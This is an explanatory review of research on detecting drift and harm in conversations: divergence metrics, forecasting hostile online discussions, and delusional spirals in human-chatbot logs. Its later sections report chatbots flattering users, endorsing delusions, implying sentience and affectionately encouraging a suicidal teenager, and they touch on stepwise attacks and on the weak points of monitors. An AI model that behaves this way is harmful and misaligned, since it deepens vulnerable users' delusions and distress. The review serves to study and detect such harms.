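*Drift No More?* tests whether a model moves further and further from what a stronger model would do. At each turn, the researchers showed a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation history and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities each assigned to possible next words. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user pressed for a chattier style and personal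 anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline.

Divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, rather than growing without limit. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted the line ΔD = a + bD, where D is the divergence at one turn and ΔD is the change by the next. The level is −a/b, the value of D at which the average change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4.

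The paper interprets the negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but the results are better evidence against steady growth in drift than for such a force. Values that varied at random around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns. Reminding the models of their goal reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer task. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for the 8B model to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

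### Why the results are compatible

These studies seem to disagree about whether drift continues or stops, largely because they measure different quantities. *Drift No More?* measures the divergence between two models given the same conversation history. If the conversation moves from tax to football, both models can change topic with it, so the divergence between them stays flat while anchor distance rises.

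The two studies of models in conversation both measure distance from the opening, but over very different spans. The 20-turn debates may cover only the early rise that Kong and colleagues saw before the distance levelled off. The debates also began with a definite topic to drift from, which the longer runs lacked. Pooling 10 rounds into a block also averages out digressions that would show up in a single message. Since the studies used different encoders, a distance of 0.192 in one has no exact equivalent in the other.

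The vocabulary results are compatible because a cumulative count of distinct words can't fall, even when the entropy within each turn, which the debate study measured, does. If a model uses 50 distinct words per turn and 48 of them have appeared before, the count still grows by two each turn. Shorter messages could also explain part of the fall in entropy. A monitor that tracked total vocabulary would miss a narrowing that a per-turn measure could pick up.

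### People talking to chatbots

The voice experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* is one of the few sources of evidence on how far people drift. Participants spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, or 16 turns on average, about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers used each speaker's first three turns as the anchor and measured how far each later turn was from it. Users drifted further than the model whether it was told to argue one side, the other or neither. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and present the results only as curves.

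The gap may be partly an artefact of message length, because very short remarks have uninformative embeddings and people probably make more of them than a model does. The model's instructions also included the topic, which would tend to keep its messages close to the opening.

Even so, the result is a good reason to track each speaker's drift separately, because a service that measured only the chatbot's replies could miss most of the user's drift. The user would need a higher threshold, since wide drift is normal for users. The chatbot should drift less, so a moderate shift in its replies might be a stronger warning sign than a large shift in the user's messages.

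The chatbot's instructions also affected drift. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, the conversations moved steadily away from their opening. In the other two groups, the conversations stayed fairly stable and later moved back towards their opening. An operator who rewrites a chatbot's instructions may therefore have to measure baseline drift again.

### What real chat logs show

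No published study appears to measure how anchor distance or lexical diversity normally changes during conversations in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chatbot logs. The best evidence on drift by genre still comes from the synthetic rewriting conversations in *ConvoDrift*. But researchers have measured several features of real logs that would affect a baseline.

Most logged conversations are too short to drift. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and over 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one question and one answer. An average over all conversations would mostly describe chats with no second turn to compare with the first.

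In longer conversations, users often move on to something new. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations into types. Opening requests account for 27.07% and later new requests for 40.40%, or about 1.5 new requests per conversation after the opening one. These new requests include complete changes of subject, but also the first real question after "hi" and a second translation job on the same theme.

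Jin and colleagues used a narrower category for their own collection, in which 1,058 recruited participants brought their own tasks to a chatbot. Completely new requests made up 12.5% of user messages and first requests 25.2%, so there was about one change of task for every two conversations. Most of the other messages extended the previous task. These conversations had a median of eight messages, and longer ones probably contain more changes. Soni, Spillane and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue*, found that one of the two speakers generally made more of the transitions in 215 telephone conversations between people.

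Conversations also differ in structure. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns, found by reading 50 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM. Some users paste in a long text and ask questions about it, others ask a string of loosely related questions, and others repeatedly correct one thing, such as a faulty program. Anchor distance would probably jump after the pasted text and then stay level, step distance would be high throughout the loosely related questions, and both would stay low during the corrections. These predictions are based on how the metrics work, and nobody seems to have tested them on the logs.

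*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study of vocabulary in 8,133 real conversations, provides the clearest warning about baselines. It measured how much of a user's vocabulary, excluding grammatical words, appears in the user's last message. The median was about 55% in conversations with two user messages and about 18% in those with five or more, which looks like rapid drift away from the original wording.

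Tannenbaum then calculated what share of the vocabulary the last message would cover if its words were drawn at random from everything the user had written. Across all lengths, the expected median was 34.4% in a commercial collection, and the observed median was 35.6%. In PRISM, a public collection, the expected median was 35.6% and the observed median was 36.4%. Nearly all the apparent drift arose because one message makes up a smaller share of a longer conversation.

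### Choosing a fair comparison

A service should compare a conversation with harmless ones of the same length and kind, because harmless conversations normally drift too. In an invented example, a conversation has an anchor distance of 0.70 at turn 40. If it is a coding conversation, and harmless ones average 0.45 at that turn with a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 2.5 standard deviations above average and may deserve attention. If it is a travel conversation, and harmless ones average 0.68, it is unremarkable. The conversations compared should also use the same model, instructions and encoder, since each can change the score.

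Conversation length is related to the kind of conversation, so matching on length alone is not enough. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that learning, advice, reflection and ideation produce longer WildChat conversations than tasks with a single output. A group of long conversations will therefore contain a large share of personal and exploratory talk. The same study found that the mix of topics changed substantially over time, so a baseline can go out of date even if the software stays the same.

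Public logs are a risky substitute for a service's own data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that 39% of conversations in WildChat-4.8M, the largest version of the collection, share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. These look like automated requests, and they became much more common after September 2024. A baseline that includes them would partly measure automated traffic.

Long conversations are scarce. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 202 conversations of 5 to 507 turns, labelled for manipulative behaviour. Each long conversation also provides less information than the same number of independent turns would, because neighbouring turns tend to have similar scores. If ρ is the correlation between one turn's score and the next, a conservative estimate of the number of independent observations in n turns is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is about 15 for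 500 turns and a ρ of 0.94.

Ignoring dependence within conversations makes weak patterns look solid. In Schessl's data, 65 associations between metrics and labels passed a standard test, but 30 of them were no longer significant after a correction for this dependence. All the conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns, so the share of associations that lose significance may differ elsewhere. A baseline still needs many separate conversations from many users, because a handful of very long ones is not enough.

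Comparing a conversation with others of its kind is also difficult because its kind can change as it drifts, as in the invented maths chat. If the service updates the label during the conversation, it will eventually compare the maths chat with others full of grand personal claims, and the score will look normal. If it keeps the opening label, the maths chat will stand out, but so will the harmless recipe chat that turned into a travel plan.

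One compromise is to keep the original label as the anchor until the user clearly changes the subject, then set a new one. This depends on detecting the change reliably. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on conversations made by joining the openings of unrelated ones, and most got worse at detecting the switch the later it came. The maths user never switches abruptly like this, so the rule would keep the original anchor.

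## What has research on hostile online discussions shown about early warning?

Researchers have used matched comparisons since 2018 to try to predict hostility between people, and theirs is the longest-running test of early warning in conversation. The task is called Conversations Gone Awry, after the paper that introduced it. A detector reads a discussion one comment at a time and decides after each comment whether to raise an alarm. It is correct if it raises an alarm before a personal attack, or if it raises none in a discussion without an attack.

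### The two datasets

The first dataset comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so Zhang and colleagues used an automatic toxicity classifier to find candidates among some 50 million conversations, then had people check those candidates. They paired each conversation that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same talk page, which keeps the topic roughly constant. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later expanded the set from 1,270 conversations to 4,188 and paired conversations of similar length, which removes length as a confound.

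The second dataset comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. A conversation counts as harmful if a moderator removed a comment for breaking the forum's rule against rudeness and hostility. The dataset had 6,842 conversations in 2019, and *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes a version with 20,576.

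Each dataset has a flaw that affects the results. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran a toxicity classifier over the original ChangeMyView set and found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia. Some apparent forecasts on ChangeMyView may therefore only detect hostility that has already begun. The Wikipedia set excludes conversations with any earlier rudeness, so it contains few discussions that became heated and then recovered, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

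Both sets are half harmful and half harmless, and their conversations average only about five comments.

### Counting words in the opening

The first results, from 2018, came from a simpler version of the task. Zhang and colleagues gave a statistical model the first comment and reply from both conversations in a pair, and the model had to pick the conversation that would end in an attack. Accuracy on this task is close to what AUROC measures, so an accuracy of 55% corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.55.

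The number of words predicted no better than guessing. Counts of positive and negative words from a sentiment lexicon gave 55.4% accuracy, and counts of 5,000 individual vocabulary items gave 56.7%. A set of 38 politeness features gave 60.5%. These record whether a comment contains, for example, thanks, a greeting, a direct question or a hedge such as "I think". Adding the type of opening (such as a request for help or a complaint about a moderator's decision) raised accuracy to 61.6%, well below the 72% that people achieved.

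The politeness features are also easy to interpret. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common in conversations that later turned hostile, while thanks, greetings and hedges were more common in those that stayed civil. The other person's language also carried some of the signal. When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the reply tended to contain more second-person pronouns, perhaps because the person replying was already pushing back.

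The most relevant result for early warning comes from the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment. On these pairs, the sentiment lexicon and the vocabulary counts fell to chance, while the politeness features and opening types together reached 67.4% accuracy. The simpler measures worked only when the attack was close, which is when a warning is least useful.

### Measuring drift directly

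All those features describe the opening of a conversation, so they don't measure drift. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) tested drift on the same data, using an idea from research on ecosystems and other systems that can collapse suddenly. As such a system nears its tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements fluctuate more.

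Litchiowong analyzed the 652 Wikipedia conversations with at least ten comments, 389 of which ended in an attack. One of the measures was lexical divergence, which is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between consecutive comments. Litchiowong computed its variance in a moving window of five comments, then checked whether the variance was rising or falling over the last five comments before the attack, or before the end of the conversation if it stayed civil.

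The variance fell in both groups, and more steeply before attacks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average trend was −0.327 for conversations that turned hostile and −0.125 for civil ones. This difference of 0.36 standard deviations was larger than for any other measure in the study. If the trends are normally distributed, the hostile conversation would show the steeper fall in about 60% of random pairs of one hostile and one civil conversation, compared with 50% by chance. The simple version of the theory doesn't predict this pattern. After seeing the result, Litchiowong argued that the variance peaks a little earlier and collapses as the conversation breaks down. The variance of VADER sentiment scores did not differ reliably between the groups.

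A second test was closer to real use because it tried to predict the outcome from the first 60% of each conversation. A model that used toxicity, sentiment and lexical divergence had an AUROC of 0.552. Adding a measure of how the link between successive sentiment scores changed over time raised this to 0.618. The best combination, which also used a classifier of conversational moves such as apologies, reached 0.628. The course of the conversation was thus more informative than its average sentiment or toxicity, which is the main premise of drift metrics. But 0.628 is weak, and Litchiowong concludes that these features are not enough to forecast individual conversations reliably.

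The pattern was also weaker on ChangeMyView. Litchiowong reports four indicators for 1,169 conversations there, none of which is lexical divergence. Only one of the four differed significantly between the groups, by 0.16 standard deviations.

### What learning added

CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built in 2019, was the first neural model for the live version of the task. They trained it to generate the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then to predict attacks from the labelled ones. Without the first stage, it did no better than guessing, because a few thousand labelled examples were too few to learn from.

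*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) later compared 13 models, including CRAFT, under identical conditions. The table lists two simpler methods that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had tested on the Wikipedia dataset, followed by some of the 2025 paper's results on the same dataset, averaged over five training runs. The simpler methods' accuracies are calculated from their recall and false-positive rates.

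| Method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Average warning (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, updated after every comment | 60.6% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Politeness features and opening types, latest two comments | 60.6% | 41.2% | not reported |
| CRAFT | 64.8% | 40.5% | 3.5 |
| BERT-base, a small pretrained language model | 66.5% | 33.4% | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, a bigger one of the same kind | 68.2% | 33.3% | 3.6 |
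| Gemma2 9B, a fine-tuned large language model | 69.2% | 36.9% | 3.6 |

(CRAFT's original results were 66.5% accuracy and a 44.1% false-positive rate on Wikipedia, and 63.4% and 50.7% on ChangeMyView, with warnings three and four comments ahead on average.)

Replacing word counts with a fine-tuned language model raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and cut false alarms by more than a third. Even the word-count method used a classifier that had learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each word. An untrained drift metric would not have that advantage.

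On ChangeMyView, CRAFT had an accuracy of 62.8% and a false-positive rate of 55.5%, compared with 71.0% and 34.2% for Gemma2. Gemma2's average warning time was shorter, at 3.9 comments against 4.7 for CRAFT, but this doesn't mean it is worse at early prediction, because the average includes only correct alarms and a detector that raises alarms readily tends to raise them early. A detector that flagged every conversation at the first comment would have the longest possible warning time and a false-positive rate of 100%.

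Warnings can come hours before an attack because people often take a long time to reply. More than half of CRAFT's correct warnings on Wikipedia came at least three hours before the attack, and 39% came at least 12 hours before.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tried to get earlier warnings by training BERT on unfinished conversations as well as nearly complete ones. On Wikipedia, the share of forecasts that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, and accuracy fell slightly. On ChangeMyView, the same change reduced accuracy to 56.5%, below CRAFT's 60.5% in their tests. They attribute this to the earlier toxic comments in that dataset, because cutting one mislabelled conversation into several training examples repeats the error.

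It is less clear that the models learned to follow the course of a conversation. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the order of comments in both training and testing, CRAFT's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView. When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 only the latest comment each time, its accuracy on ChangeMyView fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from information in single comments. That is discouraging for drift metrics, which measure the course of a conversation and ignore most of what a good reader would notice in a comment.

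Context mattered more for withdrawing a warning. Tran and colleagues counted the conversations in which a model predicted an attack but no longer did by the end. Gemma2's correct reversals outnumbered its wrong ones by 1.8% of all conversations when it saw the full conversation, but the wrong ones outnumbered the correct ones by 4.7% when it saw only the latest comment.

Forecasting is still far harder than detection. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained a small language model, BART, on the Wikipedia set. It was 95.5% accurate when given the whole conversation including the attack, 65.4% when given everything except the attack, and 55.6% when given only the first two comments. GPT-4o, given four worked examples but no special training, was 65.1% accurate and predicted an attack in 73.6% of conversations, although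 only half contained one. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a current frontier model might do better.

The choice of harmless examples can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. On a different set of ChangeMyView discussions, the same BART model forecast attacks with 84.2% accuracy, and the best method in the study reached 93.8%. But the harmless conversations in that set end with a comment that changed the original poster's mind. A deployed detector would have to distinguish conversations heading for an attack from ordinary disagreements, which is much harder than distinguishing them from successful persuasion.

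### Why a threshold on tension causes false alarms

Up to 2026, every detector of this kind raised an alarm as soon as its estimated risk of an attack passed a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues argue that this rule assumes the outcome is already decided. A heated argument can cool down because someone apologises, or because a comment that looked sarcastic turns out to be sincere. By then, a detector that responds to the current tension will already have raised the alarm.

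The way researchers train the models makes this worse. Each training conversation stops just before its final comment, and its label shows only how it ended. The models therefore learn what a conversation looks like just before an attack, but get little training on tense moments mid-conversation that did not lead to one. Tran and colleagues found signs of the resulting overreaction when they chose the most accurate threshold for each of 30 trained models. The chosen thresholds averaged 0.65, and 28 of them were above 0.5.

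Crossing the threshold once is enough to flag a conversation, so a low error rate per comment can become a high one per conversation. Suppose each comment in a harmless discussion has an 8% chance of pushing the estimate over the threshold. If the comments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over five comments is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. Real comments aren't independent, so the true figure would differ.

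In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a tool that showed ChangeMyView users how likely their discussion was to turn hostile and whether the reply they were drafting would raise the tension. According to Kim and colleagues, 62% of the users said false positives were a common problem, and they saw these as the tool's most significant shortcoming.

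### How people decide when to warn

Kim and colleagues also ran the first experiment in which people did the live task. Nine student volunteers read ChangeMyView discussions one comment at a time and chose after each comment whether to raise an alarm or reveal the next one. After a warm-up, each volunteer judged two rounds of ten conversations and learned after each conversation whether they had been right. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations, assigned to different people each time.

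In the second round, the volunteers had a false-positive rate of 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same conversations. Their accuracy was about 70%, similar to the model's, because they also missed more attacks, with a recall of 55.6%. The sample was small. Half of the 90 judgements in each round concerned harmless conversations, so 15.6% means 7 false alarms out of 45. The first round had 11, and the drop may reflect practice or chance.

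The volunteers raised alarms at a lower estimated risk than the model did. The model's risk estimate averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model did. They also timed their alarms differently. The estimate fell after 61% of the model's alarms but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms, which suggests that people could often tell when an argument was about to cool down.

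Part of that gap is probably statistical. The model raises an alarm when its estimate has just climbed unusually high, so the estimate is likely to fall afterward anyway. The volunteers never saw the estimate, so their alarms did not coincide with its peaks in the same way.

### Simulating the next reply

Kim and colleagues then tried to give the model the same kind of patience. When the estimated risk passes the threshold, a second language model, fine-tuned on ChangeMyView discussions, writes ten plausible next comments. The detector estimates the risk again after each of them. If p is the current estimate, T the threshold and c the number of simulated comments that bring the estimate back to T or below, the rule is:

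- raise an alarm if p > T and c ≤ 7;
- otherwise wait for the next real comment and repeat.

The detector waits if at least eight of the ten simulated replies calm the discussion. In one discussion about relationships with large age gaps, a participant demanded to know another's actual opinion, and the estimate rose to 0.65. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the detector waited. The real reply lowered the estimate to 0.50, and the conversation ended without a removed comment.

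In another case, one participant told another that a crude remark added nothing to a debate about God. Nine of ten simulated replies were again calm, and the real reply did lower the estimate. But the argument later became heated again, and a moderator removed a later comment. The simulation covers only the next comment, so it could not have predicted this.

| Method on the ChangeMyView test set | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall | Average warning (comments) |
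|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B with a fixed threshold | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| With simulated replies | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| With random waiting | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| With a higher threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% | 3.7 |

The false-positive rate fell by 7.6 percentage points, but recall fell by 7.7 points, so accuracy stayed the same. In 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful, this would mean about 38 fewer false alarms and 38 more missed attacks. On real forums, where attacks are rare, the same changes would prevent many more false alarms than the number of extra attacks missed.

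Raising the original detector's threshold achieves most of this improvement without simulation. The last row of the table shows that, with the threshold set to give the same false-positive rate, the original detector catches 66.8% of attacks, compared with 68.4% with simulated replies. The researchers used the test answers to choose that threshold, which slightly inflates its recall, so the real advantage of simulation may be slightly larger than 1.6 points. It is still modest compared with the variation between training runs, where recall had a standard deviation of more than four points.

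There is better evidence that the simulations identify the right moments to wait. The estimated risk fell after 83.5% of the occasions when the detector waited, compared with 55.3% of the original model's alarms overall. The estimate started high in both cases, so the statistical effect described above can't easily explain the difference.

On Wikipedia, the method lowered the false-positive rate only slightly, from 36.7% to 35.3%, and recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. A higher threshold did better on both measures. Kim and colleagues expected the method to help little here because the dataset contains so few recoveries. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every tense moment requires ten generated comments and ten further runs of a model with nine billion parameters.

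### What applies to chatbots

The way of testing carries over directly to chatbot logs, including the pairing of harmful and harmless conversations by topic and length.

The problem of temporary tension should carry over too. A user who complains about a terrible day at work and then starts planning dinner will lower a sentiment score and then raise it again, so an alarm triggered by the low point would be false. It is less certain that the ranking of methods will carry over. Word counts and sentiment were weak predictors of attacks, but attacks may be harder to foresee than a harm that builds up over hundreds of messages.

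A personal attack is a single comment, so researchers could label thousands of conversations and measure warning time to the nearest comment. This is harder for stepwise attacks, which only sometimes have such a clear onset, and for delusional spirals, which rarely do.

A chatbot also tends to stay polite whatever the user writes, so its replies give less warning than a person's. On Wikipedia, even the replies of the person who did not go on to attack helped predict an attack. Some signals may also mean the opposite with a chatbot. Thanks and friendly greetings between editors were signs that a conversation would stay civil, but in a delusional spiral, growing warmth between user and chatbot could be part of the problem.

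The risk of waiting depends on the type of harm. Waiting for one more comment in a forum risks an insult, but in a stepwise attack the next reply may contain the dangerous instructions. In a delusional spiral, one more turn adds almost no harm, though a calm message is weak evidence that the user has stopped believing the delusion. Unlike a forum moderator, a chatbot operator controls one of the two speakers. It can generate the chatbot's next reply and check it before the user sees it, so it has to predict only what the user will write.

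## Do the statistics warn of delusional spirals and growing distress?

No published study appears to have run a drift metric on transcripts of delusional spirals. A search in late 2026 found only studies that classify the content of individual messages. For now, the usefulness of the metrics has to be inferred from the content of the transcripts, from simulated users, and from older research on the speech of people at risk of psychosis.

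### What the real transcripts contain

The best data come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Some users answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user's chats contained 31% of the messages.

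The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion. A small Gemini model read every message along with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10 on each code. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence needed a 9. The researchers then compared the model's labels with their own on 20 messages per code.

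| Behaviour | Average rate | Matches that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
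| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 9 of 10 |

(The rates are averages of each participant's own rate, so the heaviest users don't dominate them.)

Some of these labels are unreliable. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613. When the researchers drew messages at random, they confirmed only 19 of the model's 49 matches. Grand significance, one of the codes that matter most for delusions, is also one of the least reliable. If only 4 in 13 of its matches are right, its true rate could be nearer 12% than 37.5%, though 13 messages are too few for a firm estimate.

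Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133, or 61.7%, for violent ones. The confirmed messages make up about one in 2,600 of all messages, and only three users sent five or more messages with suicidal thoughts. Any estimate of warning time before such a message would therefore be based on only a few people.

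The larger gap is still the lack of a comparison group of unharmed users. Finding praise in 65% of a chatbot's messages is useless for detection if the same chatbot praised everyone that often. The researchers explicitly don't offer the codes as a way to tell delusional logs from others, and they leave building a classifier for spirals to future work.

They did look for behaviour that comes before longer conversations, which is the closest the study gets to early warning. For each code they fitted

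log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of the conversation completed).

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot implied it was sentient or described something as having grand significance.

This ratio is weaker evidence of a warning sign than it seems. The formula compares messages at the same relative position, so the ratio mostly reflects the length of the whole conversation. At the halfway point, 200 messages remain in a 400-message conversation but only 20 in a 40-message one. Romantic messages would get a high ratio if they were just more common in long conversations, even if they never came before anything else of interest. The researchers acknowledge that romance could be a result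 of heavy use as well as a cause. A live monitor also couldn't apply the formula, because the final length of an ongoing conversation isn't known.

### Sentiment may point the wrong way

An alarm triggered by falling sentiment would miss the user in the invented maths chat. It might also stay silent for most of a spiral in these logs, because praise, affection and talk of destiny tend to use positive words. Emotional distress is a main theme in only 3 of the 19 case summaries, while pseudoscientific theories and AI sentience each appear in 9.

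Averages would also hide much of the distress that does occur. If a user sends 18 enthusiastic messages that each score 0.6 and two despairing ones that each score −0.7, the average is 0.47, which is still clearly positive. Tracking the lowest score instead would catch the two despairing messages, but it would also bring back the false alarms from bad days and fiction.

The most dangerous messages can contain no negative words. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exchange between a Character.AI chatbot and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. Setzer asked what the chatbot would think if he could "come home right now", which the researchers read as a reference to suicide, and the chatbot affectionately encouraged him. A sentiment lexicon would score the question as neutral and the reply as positive.

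Park and colleagues built a detector, GAUGE, for this kind of hidden escalation. While the chatbot writes a reply, GAUGE records the probability of each word in an emotion lexicon at every step, whether or not the chatbot uses the word, and averages the results into a vector, z. The researchers derive a second vector, λ, which points towards harm, from dialogues labelled safe or harmful. The main score is the cosine of the angle between z and λ. The method adds only 2% to 3% to the running time because the language model computes the word probabilities anyway.

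On a test set of dialogues about emotional and mental health risks, GAUGE's best version had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. ToxicBERT, a classifier for abusive language, scored 0.34, so it usually rated harmless dialogues as more toxic than harmful ones, evidently because harmful conversations of this kind can sound nicer than ordinary ones.

The GAUGE study comes closest to testing a word-list signal for growing distress, but it didn't test the signal on delusional spirals. It gave each dialogue a single score, so it doesn't show how early a warning would come. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which a transcript doesn't include. Park and colleagues warn that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might score as harmful because it focuses on negative feelings.

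### Word lists for spirals

A list of target words for delusional spirals is easy to draw up. During 2025, people posted long texts on Reddit and elsewhere that a chatbot persona had written, either alone or with them. Many of these texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion, glyphs and flames, and some ended with alchemical symbols as a kind of signature. Target-vocabulary density would be high in such texts and close to zero in most other conversations.

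The listed words also appear in harmless conversations. The programming question "Why does my recursion never reach the base case?" has a density of 0.11, because one of its nine words is on the list. Geometry lessons mention spirals, and font designers discuss glyphs. The list also misses some relevant messages, such as "this is a conversation between two sentient beings", which a participant in the chat logs wrote and which scores 0. Requiring several of the words together would help, and alchemical symbols are probably rarer in harmless chats, but nobody appears to have published how often either occurs in them. Those rates would have to be very low to keep false alarms from outnumbering real cases, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

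The list would also miss many people, because a harmful conversation need not include words like "glyph". The list comes from texts that users chose to publish, and the private logs are more varied. One participant believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, another believed they had found a new branch of mathematics, and a third fell in love with a character from a screenplay.

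The vocabulary is also unlikely to last. It spread largely through GPT-4o, and newer models tend to use other words. Pydantic, a software company, counted 8,149 proposed code changes on GitHub containing the word "seam" in 2025 and 685,143 in 2026 up to the start of September. It traced the 84-fold increase largely to Anthropic's coding tool. The word is harmless, but its spread shows how fast a model's word choices can change the text being monitored. Model updates could therefore cause a list of spiral vocabulary to miss spirals or flag innocent conversations.

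### Fixation, repetition and new sessions

Anchor distance should pick up some of the cases in the logs. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics and came to believe they could see into the future. If either change happened within a single conversation, the distance from the opening would grow, as it did in the harmless recipe chat.

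Other users finished on a subject close to the one they started with. One asked for mind-blowing insights into philosophy and reality, and the chatbot supplied increasingly ungrounded mystical physics. The user's belief grew while the subject stayed much the same, so anchor distance might hardly have changed.

A third problem is that many spirals run across sessions. The median conversation in the logs has 14 messages, or about seven turns, and the anchor resets after each conversation. One user pasted a ritual text, meant to preserve the chatbot's personality, into conversation after conversation. The belief was already present when each of those sessions began, so each would show little drift. A service would have to link a user's sessions and keep an anchor from before the spiral began, but its operators wouldn't know when that was.

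Conversation length is not a simple guide either. Of the 14 participants who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, including four who had it in the first 6%. Some may have returned to ordinary use after their worst period, which would put their longest conversation early in the record.

Rituals should lower lexical diversity and step distance because they repeat the same phrases. But users who invent a mystical system or a theory of physics also invent terms for it, which raises diversity. Without measurements, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

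There is slightly better evidence that user and chatbot converge. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Part of that increase arises because romantic messages are concentrated in certain conversations, where any message is more likely than average to have a romantic one nearby. The ratio also measures content, and two messages can both express romantic interest without sharing many words. The chatbots often restated what the user had just written, which would raise word overlap, but good listeners do that too, so high overlap need not indicate harm.

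### Predicting psychosis from speech

Psychiatric research offers some support for measuring the distance between neighbouring pieces of text. Disorganised speech, in which one sentence doesn't follow from the last, is a classic sign of psychosis. In 2007, Elvevåg and colleagues showed that latent semantic analysis, an early way of turning text into vectors, could detect this incoherence in people with schizophrenia.

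In 2015, Bedi and colleagues tried to predict psychosis from interviews with 34 young people whom clinicians already considered at high risk. Five of them developed it within two and a half years. A classifier based on the lowest coherence between consecutive phrases and two features of grammar separated the five from the other 29 without error. With five cases, a perfect result can easily be luck, and a rule that predicted psychosis for nobody would have been right 85% of the time.

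Corcoran and colleagues tried a similar method in 2018 on a larger group of 59 people, of whom 19 developed psychosis. It was 83% accurate, compared with 68% for always predicting no psychosis. The same classifier was 79% accurate on the original 34 people. The signal seems real, but both accuracies are well below the perfect score that first drew attention to the method.

Applying these results to chatbots requires extrapolation. The participants were already under clinical care or observation. They spoke aloud in interviews, whereas chatbot users can edit what they type and may paste in text that the chatbot wrote. The predictions also concerned the onset of illness over months or years, while a chatbot provider would want predictions for the next few days.

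Delusion and incoherence are also different symptoms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses the term "delusions" instead of "psychosis" because psychosis also involves hallucinations and disorganised thought. A person can hold a false belief and argue for it coherently. A metric for incoherence would flag large step distances, whereas the proposed filters for circular dialogue would flag small ones. A service that used both would need some other way to recognise a normal conversation in between.

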